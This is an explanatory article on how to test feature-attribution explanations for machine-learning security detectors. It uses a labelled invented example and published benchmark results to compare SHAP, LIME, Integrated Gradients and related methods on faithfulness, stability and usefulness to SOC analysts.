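# Testing model explanations against analyst judgement and threat intelligence

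## Attributions, analysts and threat intelligence: the background

A feature attribution gives each input to a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to a single prediction. Vendors of models that flag malware, intrusions or fraud often display these scores beside each alert so that the reader can see why the model raised it. It is hard to test whether the scores actually show why the model raised an alert. An attribution may match the model's computation, match what experts know about the attack, or help the reader decide what to do. Any of these can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

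### Alerts, triage and threat intelligence

A detector is a program that watches a stream of activity (network connections, log entries, files, payments) and raises an alert for each item that looks malicious. Some detectors are rules that a person wrote. For example, Elastic's *Potential Non-Standard Port HTTP/HTTPS connection* fires when a web process uses a port other than 80 or 443, the usual ports for web traffic. An analyst doesn't need an attribution for that alert, because the rule explains it. A learned detector computes a score from many features, using a formula learned in training. It raises an alert when the score passes a threshold, and the analyst sees only that score unless an explanation comes with it.

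In larger organisations the alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews them and responds to incidents. Its first job is triage, which means deciding whether an alert is real, how serious it is and whether to pass it on. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, of which analysts ignore 62%. The paper also illustrates what an attribution adds, using a log line about a failed password for an invalid user called "admin". The explainer SHAP would give high scores to "invalid user", to "admin" and to the sender's network address.

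To judge an alert, analysts compare it with threat intelligence, which is published or shared knowledge about attackers, their tools and the traces they leave. The simplest form is an indicator, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file or the address of a known malicious server. Malware reports describe how a particular program behaves. ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts such behaviour into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and techniques (how). MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations". Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

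One of those tactics is command and control, which covers how attackers communicate with machines they have taken over inside a victim's network. MITRE notes that attackers commonly imitate normal traffic to avoid detection. One technique under this tactic is to use an unusual port. For example, MITRE's *Non-Standard Port* (2020) cites a US government malware report that the malware TYPEFRAME has used ports 443, 8080 and 8443.

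Security people also use "attribution" to mean working out who is behind an attack, or actor attribution. *Belarusian state hackers get on the data-wiping train* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security firm ESET linked a destructive attack on a Ukrainian manufacturer to a group it tracks as FrostyNeighbor. Analysts who read feature attributions also do actor attribution as part of their work, so both senses can appear in the same sentence. But a high score for a feature such as port 8443 is not enough to identify the attacker, since the ATT&CK entry on unusual ports lists nearly seventy groups, campaigns and pieces of software.

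### An invented detector

In an invented example, a detector scores outgoing connections for signs of command and control. It starts from a base score of 0.10, which is its average output on ordinary company traffic. It then adds a fixed amount for each feature and raises an alert at 0.50. It scores one connection as follows.

| Feature | What it records | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | The destination's name appeared only recently | +0.25 |
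| Regular connection interval | The machine calls out at nearly constant gaps | +0.20 |
| Port 8443 | The port on the receiving machine | +0.15 |
| Source subnet | The block of internal addresses the connection came from | +0.12 |
| Self-signed certificate | No outside authority vouches for the server's identity | +0.05 |
| Bytes sent | The amount of outgoing data | +0.03 |
| Signed parent process | A program from a verified publisher started the connection | −0.05 |
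| Working hours | The connection took place during the working day | −0.03 |

The positive contributions come to 0.80 and the negative ones to −0.08, so the score is 0.82 and the alert goes out. Most of the list would look familiar to an analyst, but the source subnet would not, because an office's address block is no evidence of an attack. The infected machines in the training data may have happened to be in that office. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the threat, is a shortcut.

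### How SHAP and LIME divide up a score

Real detectors rarely add up their features so neatly. A new domain may matter only when the port is also unusual, and then it is unclear how much of the score belongs to each. SHAP, the explainer that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its answer from cooperative game theory. It treats the features as players who join a game one at a time. Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the score one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the subset $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

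$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected score when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change feature $i$ makes across all orders. Suppose a detector adds 0.40 only when the domain is new and the port is unusual, and the comparison traffic has neither. Whichever feature joins second adds the whole 0.40, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.20. In the invented detector, the features don't interact, so every order gives the same changes and the Shapley values are the numbers in the table.

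Shapley values and the base score always sum to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. The name can mislead, because many wrong ways of dividing the invented alert's score would also sum to 0.82, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are right. Computing the values exactly takes a lot of computation because the formula runs over every subset of features, and there are 256 subsets for eight features and more than a million for twenty. In practice, SHAP software either samples subsets or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

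*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not in general recover the Shapley values.

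The two methods can therefore disagree badly about the same model. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods' feature rankings for one neural network on a standard intrusion dataset and found a correlation of −0.137. An analyst who switched from one method to the other would have seen an almost unrelated ranking of features, even though the detector had not changed.

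### Compared with what?

Most models need a value for every input, so an explainer cannot leave a feature out and must replace its value instead. The replacement comes from a baseline, which is either one reference input or a background sample of many. Every score in the attribution is therefore relative to that baseline.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how Shapley values depend on the baseline, using a model that adds its four inputs. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4) and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a baseline of twos, they would be −1, 0, 1 and 2, on top of a base value of 8. Both sets of values are correct, and each adds up to the model's output of 10 when its base value is included.

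The same thing happens with the invented alert. The table compares the connection with ordinary company traffic, in which port 8443 hardly ever appears. Suppose an engineer replaces this background traffic with otherwise identical traffic from a software team whose test servers all listen on 8443. The port's contribution falls from +0.15 to zero, the base score rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the total is still 0.82. A reader who saw only the second attribution might wrongly conclude that the detector doesn't use the port.

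*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to fit the contrastive question the user wants answered. In triage, that question is usually why a connection looks worse than benign traffic, so El-Mahmoud and colleagues use benign traffic as the background in their version of SHAP. That choice is defensible but not neutral, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist.

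Explainers also differ in how they fill in missing values. An explainer can draw them without regard to the features it has kept, but this may produce impossible connections, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP flags. The attribution then depends partly on how the model treats impossible traffic. An explainer can instead draw values that fit the features it has kept, which avoids impossible inputs but can give credit to features the model does not use. Suppose the data also record each machine's department, the detector never reads that column, and one department occupies the whole suspicious subnet. Knowing the department then reveals the subnet, which changes the expected score, so the department receives some of the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that some established approaches give non-zero scores to features the model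 never references. Saying only that SHAP was used is therefore an incomplete description of an attribution, because a tester also needs the background data and the rule for filling in missing values.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what experts consider good reasons. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) clearly distinguished the two for language models and complained that researchers often conflated them. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a reader's decisions, speed or understanding on a task. An explanation can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two.

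Suppose a vendor trains an explainer to imitate analysts' old case notes. For the invented alert, the explainer assigns +0.32 to the self-signed certificate and zero to the port and the subnet. The analyst finds this convincing, looks up the certificate, finds it in a report on a known malware family and isolates the machine. The explanation was plausible and useful, but the certificate had changed the score by only 0.05. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a more extreme case, in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers would make better decisions because they would distrust a prediction explained by punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

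In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held out from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The explanation was implausible, since no expert on religion would give those words as reasons, but it was very probably right about the model, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It was also useful, because it showed the developers that the classifier would do badly elsewhere. The +0.12 for the source subnet is the same kind of finding.

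Usefulness is the easiest of the three to take for granted. An attribution might correctly put a new domain and a regular interval at the top, and any analyst might agree, but an analyst who already has the domain's age and the connection times on screen would have escalated the alert anyway. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, looked for a benefit by asking students to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct. The students were right 61% of the time with SHAP values and 59% without, a difference too small to count. (The task was predicting people's incomes, not security, and the students found some of the explanations counter-intuitive, so this is not a pure specimen.)

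### Why a real model has no answer key

A detector's accuracy is simple to test in principle, because someone can eventually establish whether the machine was infected. There is no comparable way to check a detector's reasons, except for the invented detector, whose contributions are fixed in advance. An engineer can read every parameter of a neural network and still not have a list of reasons, because the calculation mixes the features together and any method of separating their contributions depends on choices such as the baseline.

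People cannot supply the correct explanations either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". They also reject human labels of the evidence a model should have used, partly because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. When a detector flags a harmless backup job, for example, an expert has no threat to describe, but the explanation must still identify what pushed the score over the threshold.

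This matters especially in security, where expert knowledge is plentiful and it is tempting to judge attributions against it. An analyst writing up the invented alert would name the new domain, the regular interval and perhaps port 8443. These details describe how the malware behaves, and the analyst would name them even if the detector had used only the subnet. In that case, an attribution that left out the subnet would agree better with the analyst but be wrong about the model.

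Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) give a typical example in *SoK*, where they write that a detector's decision on a port scan is trustworthy if the model picks out a high number of short connections with few successful logins. This is a sensible standard for the detector, but the analyst sees the detector's reasons only through the explainer. A mismatch could therefore mean a bad detector or a bad explainer, and a match could come from an explainer that merely produces what analysts like to see. For malware detection, Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, treat agreement with human explanations and faithfulness to the model as separate dimensions of evaluation.

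Jacovi and Goldberg propose testing whether an explainer is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find some input on which it misleads. In practice, testers assess this indirectly. Removal tests neutralise the top-ranked features and measure how far the model's score falls. Other tests use models with reasons that the tester planted, compare explanations with features that analysts or threat intelligence name as relevant, or examine the decisions of people who read the explanations.

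### Three levels of evaluation

Substitutes also differ in how closely they resemble real work. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a three-level scheme that many later studies use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe application-grounded evaluation as "real humans, real tasks". In security, working analysts would triage real alerts, some with attributions and some without, and the tester would count missed attacks, false alarms and minutes spent. This level of evaluation requires the most resources, because experts' time is scarce and the experiment needs careful design, but it is the only one that directly measures whether an explanation serves its purpose. They also propose a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by a human colleague would have helped.

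Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task. The participants can be lay people, so the study costs less and can include more of them. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. These studies can show whether people understand an explanation or can use it under time pressure, but not whether it would help a SOC analyst with forty other alerts waiting do better.

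Functionally grounded evaluation uses no participants, so it needs no recruitment or ethics approval. A program computes a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation or the result of a removal test, and can process thousands of alerts overnight. The meaning of the result depends entirely on the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used, and they list the links between the levels as open problems.

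*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent features, in a study of 3,735 case reviews that included professional fraud analysts. Standard measures of faithfulness and sparsity did not predict which explanations people found clear or helpful. None of the eight versions made the reviewers more accurate, though explanations did make them more confident. A removal test may still be good evidence about the model, but a vendor who claims that explanations will improve analysts' decisions also needs an experiment that measures those decisions.

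## Testing whether an attribution reflects the model

If a feature drove an alert, removing it should lower the model's score. Most faithfulness tests assume this. A tester would normally start with a removal test against a random baseline, then measure faithfulness correlation and monotonicity. Two further checks leave the alert unchanged. One scrambles the model's weights, which should change the explanation. The other only reruns the explainer, which should produce the same explanation again.

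### The removal test

The tester ranks the features by attribution score, neutralises those at the top and runs the model again. Neutralising a feature means replacing its value with one that carries no sign of an attack, such as zero or a value typical of ordinary traffic. In the invented detector, this cancels the feature's contribution. Neutralising the four highest-ranked features (the new domain, the regular interval, port 8443 and the source subnet) lowers one connection's score from 0.82 to 0.10.

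That fall means little until the tester compares it with the fall from removing four features at random. The eight contributions add up to 0.72, so removing a random four lowers the score by 0.36 on average, to 0.46. Of the 70 possible sets of four, only the top-ranked four bring the score as low as 0.10.

Removing the features one at a time is also useful. The table below includes the vendor's case-notes explainer, which gave +0.32 to the self-signed certificate and nothing to the port or the subnet. We assume here that its other five scores are correct.

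| Features removed | Correct attribution | Case-notes attribution | Random order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

After four removals, the case-notes explainer looks reasonably good because it got the domain and the interval right. Its mistake shows only at the first removal, where neutralising the certificate lowers the score to 0.77, a smaller fall than neutralising a random feature would produce on average. A tester who reported only the four-feature result would have passed an explainer whose top reason hardly affected the model's score.

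Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, use the whole curve instead. They call the score after *k* removals the descriptive accuracy and summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. In the invented example, the average score over the four removals is about 0.32 for the correct attribution, 0.48 for the case-notes attribution and 0.60 for a random order.

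### Faithfulness correlation and monotonicity

A removal test uses only the ranking. An explainer that gave the new domain 0.90 and the next three features almost nothing would pass as easily as the correct one, provided the order was right. Faithfulness correlation also uses the scores. The tester picks a random set of features, adds up their attribution scores, replaces the features with baseline values and records how far the model's output falls. After many repetitions, the tester computes the correlation between the sums and the falls. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, give a formula that amounts to

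$$\mu_F=\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}g_i,\;\; f(x)-f(x_{S\leftarrow b})\Bigr)$$

Here $g_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$, $f(x)$ is the model's output, and $x_{S\leftarrow b}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to their baseline values $b$. Every set $S$ has the same size. On the invented alert, the correct attribution gets exactly 1, because each fall in the output equals the sum of the removed features' scores, and the case-notes attribution gets about 0.53. The correlation does not depend on scale, so an explainer that doubled every correct score would still get 1.

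A low correlation can come from interactions between the model's features rather than an error in the explainer. The detector that adds 0.40 only when the domain is new and the port is unusual has Shapley values of 0.20 for each feature. Removing the domain, the port or both lowers the score by the same 0.40. No two numbers can match all three results by addition, so the test penalises even the exact Shapley values. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attribution with the best possible correlation for every choice of sets would also come first on six measures that use only the ranking. But the proof assumes that such an attribution exists, and there may be none for a model whose features interact strongly.

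Monotonicity checks the order of the features. The tester sets every feature to its baseline value and restores them one at a time, from least to most important, to see whether the model's score keeps rising. Restoring a feature with a negative contribution lowers the score, however. In the invented detector, the tester restores the signed parent process (−0.05) and working hours (−0.03) first, and the score falls from 0.10 to 0.02 before rising to 0.82. A tester who required a rise at every step would reject a correct attribution. A fairer rule is that each step should add at least as much as the step before.

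Kalakoti and colleagues also give a formula for monotonicity that compares two inputs. If a set of features has a smaller total attribution in one input than in the other, removing the set should affect the model's output less for that input. Published monotonicity figures are therefore comparable only when they were calculated the same way.

### Scrambling the model and repeating the run

An explainer can produce plausible output that does not depend on the model. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in a picture. Its output could pass for an explanation of an image classifier, but it would be the same for every classifier.

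Adebayo and colleagues, working with image models, describe a way to test whether an explanation reflects what the model learned. The tester replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, runs the explainer again on the same input and compares the two explanations. Replacing the weights erases what the model learned, so a faithful explanation should look quite different. Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of some widely used explainers depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data.

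For a security alert, the tester can compare the top ten features before and after scrambling the detector's weights. Suppose that scrambling the invented detector shifts most of the score to bytes sent and working hours. The correct attribution shifts too, but the case-notes explainer still puts the certificate first. Failing this check disqualifies an explainer, but passing it doesn't show that the explainer is right, because an explanation can respond to the weights and still rank the features wrongly. A detector made of decision trees has no weights of this kind, but the tester can retrain it on shuffled labels instead. None of the security benchmarks described below includes this check in its criteria, even though it needs no altered inputs.

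The last check is stability across repeated runs. LIME, the sampling version of SHAP, and LEMNA, an explainer designed for security data, all use random samples, so two runs on the same alert can give different answers. Warnecke and colleagues measure stability as the share of top-ranked features that two runs have in common. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to the top ten features, using two random seeds. The table also includes the overlap expected between two random lists of ten.

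| Data | Features | Random lists | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 135 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Windows malware families | 100 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 | not applicable |
| Network intrusion | 39 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

On the PDF data, two runs of LIME shared little more than one feature in ten, not far above chance. An analyst who reopened an alert would see almost entirely different reasons. Fixing the random seed would make the list repeatable but no more trustworthy. Larger samples should help but would take longer. Explainers with no random step scored a perfect 1.0, but so would an explainer that named the same ten features for every alert.

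Fan and colleagues measured a related property on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained four nearly identical forests, with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, and compared the explanations across them. The overlap was around 0.85 for LIME and SHAP, and below 0.4 for LEMNA. LIME was much steadier on these forests than on the neural networks in the table, so a stability figure for an explainer means little unless it is reported with the model it was measured on.

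### Altered inputs that could not exist

The main difficulty with removal tests, and with every other test that alters the input, is that the altered input may be impossible. One of the 5G traffic datasets in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) contains several exact relationships between features. The total byte count is the sum of the bytes sent in each direction. The number of hops from the destination is 255 minus the packet's time-to-live value, a counter that falls by one at each router. A tester who neutralises the time-to-live value but not the number of hops creates a record that no network could produce.

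The detector was not trained on such records, so its score may fall because the record is unusual rather than because the counter mattered. The score may also barely change even though the detector uses the counter, if the detector can get the same information from the number of hops.

Android malware raises the same problem. Fan and colleagues described each app by 295 yes-or-no features, mostly the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. If a test switches off the permission to send text messages but not the function that sends them, the altered record describes an app that would fail at its main task. The random baseline gives some protection because random removals also produce unrealistic records, but those records may not be equally unrealistic. Before trusting a removal test, a tester can at least count how many altered records break known rules.

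One remedy is realistic replacement, in which the tester takes the new values from real benign records and replaces linked features together, so that the hop count and the counter come from the same connection. The result then depends on which records supply the values, so the tester needs many draws for each alert. Values chosen to fit the rest of the record can also put back the information that the tester meant to remove. For instance, if a machine's department reveals its subnet, a replacement subnet that fits the department will usually be the original one, and the score will not change.

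Retraining is another way to avoid strange inputs. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from all the training data, trains a new model and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss after a random deletion. Because the new model is trained without the deleted features, their absence is normal in its inputs. But it is a different model, so it may learn from the hop count what the old one learned from the counter, and lose no accuracy. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani cite a malware study by Vo and colleagues that retrained classifiers on only the features SHAP ranked highest. Performance fell in some cases and rose slightly in others. Such a result shows how informative the features are, but not which features the original detector used. The method also takes a lot of computation, since comparing six explainers and a random ranking at five levels of removal requires training 35 models.

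The most convincing changes keep the file or the traffic working. The tester edits the program or the packets, confirms that they still function and extracts the features again. Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning...*, describe one such technique, from research on evading detectors, that searches for changes to a packet's contents that preserve its original function. Testing this way is slow and needs separate tools for each file format or protocol. One edit may also change several features at once, so the tester cannot always tell which of them lowered the score. Some features cannot be edited at all, such as the date on which a domain first appeared.

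Realistic replacement is probably the best default for a detector that reads tables of traffic statistics, with working changes for a few important cases. If a detector has planted reasons, the tester already knows the right answer and doesn't need to remove anything.

### Which explainers did best on security models

Warnecke and colleagues ran removal tests on four neural networks from earlier security research. Drebin+ detects Android malware from an app's permissions and code features, while DAMD uses the app's raw instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in source code. They removed features by setting them to zero in most of the systems, but in DAMD they replaced instructions with ones that do nothing.

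Three of the six explainers use the network's internal parameters. Gradients measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each feature. Integrated Gradients adds up those sensitivities along a path from a baseline to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The other three, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, only query the model. The table gives the area under each removal curve, where lower is better.

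| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated Gradients scored best on three systems and slightly below LIME on the fourth. SHAP came last on three. The results for DAMD may reflect how much computation the methods were given as much as how good they are. A DAMD app can have more than 500,000 features, and LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies of each input, which is very few for finding the instructions that matter. LEMNA also spread its scores across many features. For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 features as clearly relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048, which is more than any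 analyst would read, however faithful the list.

Bhusal and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion in tests on system logs, malware and manipulated images. Explainers that work backwards through the network, such as Integrated Gradients, identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP did.

Many malware detectors are not neural networks, so there are fewer explainers to choose from for them. Fan and colleagues compared five explainers that only query the model, using random forests trained on five collections of Android malware. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Anchor and LORE; the last two return short rules. For their removal test, they flipped the top-ranked features and counted how often the verdict changed.

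LIME ranked first and LEMNA last, both for separating malware from harmless apps and for naming the malware family. SHAP was second for naming families, but for detecting malware it fell behind both rule-based explainers, Anchor and LORE. The comparison is not quite even, because the rules for malware detection contained only about three to five features on average, so Anchor and LORE could not use most of the flips when the test allowed twenty.

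The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of model. Kalakoti and colleagues used alerts that the intrusion detection system Suricata raised at the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology over 60 days in early 2022. People had labelled groups of these alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, to reproduce those labels, and it was right on 99.6% of 4,000 test cases. They then scored four explainers on 2,000 of the alerts, including DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. In the table, sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation after a small change to the input, and complexity is how widely the explanation's scores are spread. Lower is better for both.

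| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Sensitivity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 78.4% | 0.0008 | 2.26 |
| LIME | 0.421 | 59.6% | 0.3617 | 3.03 |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 64.5% | 0.0245 | 2.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.176 | 73.7% | 0.1774 | 2.17 |

DeepLIFT scored highest on both measures of faithfulness, correlation and monotonicity. Among the other three, LIME beat SHAP and SHAP beat Integrated Gradients on correlation, but the order was reversed on monotonicity. A vendor could therefore present either LIME or Integrated Gradients as the more faithful of the two by choosing the measure after seeing the results. Guo and colleagues report that such conflicts are common and give an example from an image classifier. Choosing the measures in advance and publishing all of them guards against selective reporting.

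The low correlation for Integrated Gradients is odd because the method did well in Warnecke and colleagues' removal tests. Part of the reason may be that this network gave extreme probabilities. In the paper's worked examples, the probability that the alert is important is 100%, and if it stays there when a few features are removed, there is very little variation from which to calculate a correlation. The baseline may also have contributed. A method's good ranking in one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will perform on a different detector, so a buyer should ask for results on the detector being sold.

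### Proofs and built-in explanations

Some methods try to make the explanation correct from the start. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, which uses logic to explain detectors made of decision trees. VoTE-XAI begins with all the feature values of an alert and drops them one at a time. After each drop, it checks from the structure of the trees whether the remaining values still guarantee the verdict, whatever values the dropped features take. If not, it puts the feature back. The final set of values guarantees the verdict, and none of them can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

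These sets are correct by construction, so they were not put through a removal test. But the guarantee covers every possible combination of values for the dropped features, including combinations that could never occur in real traffic, so some features may stay in the set only to rule out impossible cases.

The comparison used 268 correctly detected attacks from three 5G datasets. On the dataset with 92 features, SHAP gave positive scores to 20–25 features per alert, while VoTE-XAI needed 6–15. On the largest dataset, with 478 features, SHAP gave positive scores to 59–90 and VoTE-XAI needed 27–41. Part of the gap arises because every positive SHAP score was counted, however small. On the 92-feature data, one VoTE-XAI explanation took about 0.002 seconds and one SHAP explanation took 0.032. But a VoTE-XAI explanation is only one minimal set of features, and an alert can have hundreds of these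 sets. Finding all of them for one type of attack in the 478-feature data took about 17 hours.

The two methods often selected different features. For one type of port scan, the total byte count appeared in about 92% of VoTE-XAI's explanations but had an average SHAP value of roughly zero. Both methods may be correct, because SHAP averages how far a feature moves the score, while VoTE-XAI includes a feature if the guarantee would fail without it, even if it rarely moves the score.

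The paper also found VoTE-XAI more stable, but it defined stability as consistency across different alerts of the same attack type. For SHAP it measured this by the range of scores, and for VoTE-XAI by how often each feature appeared, so the two results are not on the same scale. In any case, a detector may flag two port scans for different reasons, and a faithful explainer should then give different explanations.

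Shreekumar and colleagues instead built the explanation into the detector. During training, their system, XSEC, learns ten groups of features for each class and a typical pattern for each group. It classifies a record by how closely the record matches these patterns, and its explanation lists the features in the best-matching groups. The decision depends only on the matches, which ties the explanation closely to the model. But the groups are fixed after training, and each group gives all its features the same weight, so the explanation cannot show which of them mattered most.

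They tested XSEC against nine other explainers on five security datasets, in three ways:

- **Keeping the chosen features and randomising the rest.** The verdict should survive. XSEC did best on three of the five datasets.
- **Moving the chosen features into a record of another class.** The verdict should move with them. XSEC was strongest on network intrusion and competitive elsewhere.
- **Randomising only the chosen features.** The verdict should change. Occlusion did best.

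Occlusion's win is unsurprising because it scores each feature by replacing its value and recording how the output changes, which is almost what the test does. XSEC consistently beat LIME and SHAP and was much faster, explaining the PDF test files in 3.4 seconds, compared with 194 for LIME and 402 for SHAP. But XSEC can explain only its own decisions, so a SOC would have to replace its existing detector to use it. When detecting phishing websites, XSEC wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate pages, compared with 3.8% for an ordinary neural network, and each false alarm would go to an analyst.

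## Making test cases with a known answer

A real detector has no answer key, so a tester who wants to mark explanations right or wrong has to build a test case with a known answer. The tester can generate data whose class depends on chosen features, plant a signal such as a byte string or an odd header value in real samples, or use a model simple enough that each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. With generated data or a planted signal, the answer is only as reliable as the evidence that the trained model uses the intended feature.

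### Judging explainers without a key

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to evaluate explanations without a known answer. It starts with a puzzling result from retraining tests on three small image datasets. A new model lost less accuracy when trained without the 90% of features that an explainer ranked highest than when trained without a random 90%. Taken at face value, this means all three explainers tested were worse than random guessing at identifying important features.

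Cai and colleagues attribute much of this to features with negative scores. These rank last, so they are not deleted and the new model can learn from them. For example, a signed parent process lowers the invented detector's score. A new model trained without the features that raise the score could still use the missing signature to recognise attacks. The explainer would then receive a low rating even though its ranking was correct.

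They therefore reversed the test, keeping the top-ranked features and blanking out the rest. They retrained only the network's last layer, so that most of the original model stayed in place. They also ran a version that removed features in order of score size, largest first, whether positive or negative. With a good explainer, accuracy stays high in the first version and falls in the second. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, which would be about zero for a random ranking. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

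| Images and network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

The researchers had expected Integrated Gradients to perform best because it compares the input with an explicit baseline, and they took the results on the small datasets as support for the new test. When the method's performance dropped sharply on Swin-T, they blamed the method rather than the test. Both judgements are plausible, but without a known answer, a result that contradicts theory could mean that either the test or the method is flawed.

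### Synthetic data

To make a synthetic case, the tester writes a formula that turns a few chosen features into a class, generates thousands of records and trains a model on them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) has a typical example with 5,000 records and 20 features, 15 of which are noise. In its linear version, the correct share for each of the other five features is proportional to the feature's weight times the distance between its value and its average, ignoring signs.

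That key describes the formula, but the trained model may compute the same labels differently. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that keys from synthetic data are trustworthy only with handcrafted models, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. Many benchmarks assume that the model uses the intended features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for example, puts geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the class. The assumption is fairly safe there, although a model might still use only one corner of each shape. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about human readers, also warns that a highly accurate model may not rely on the intended features.

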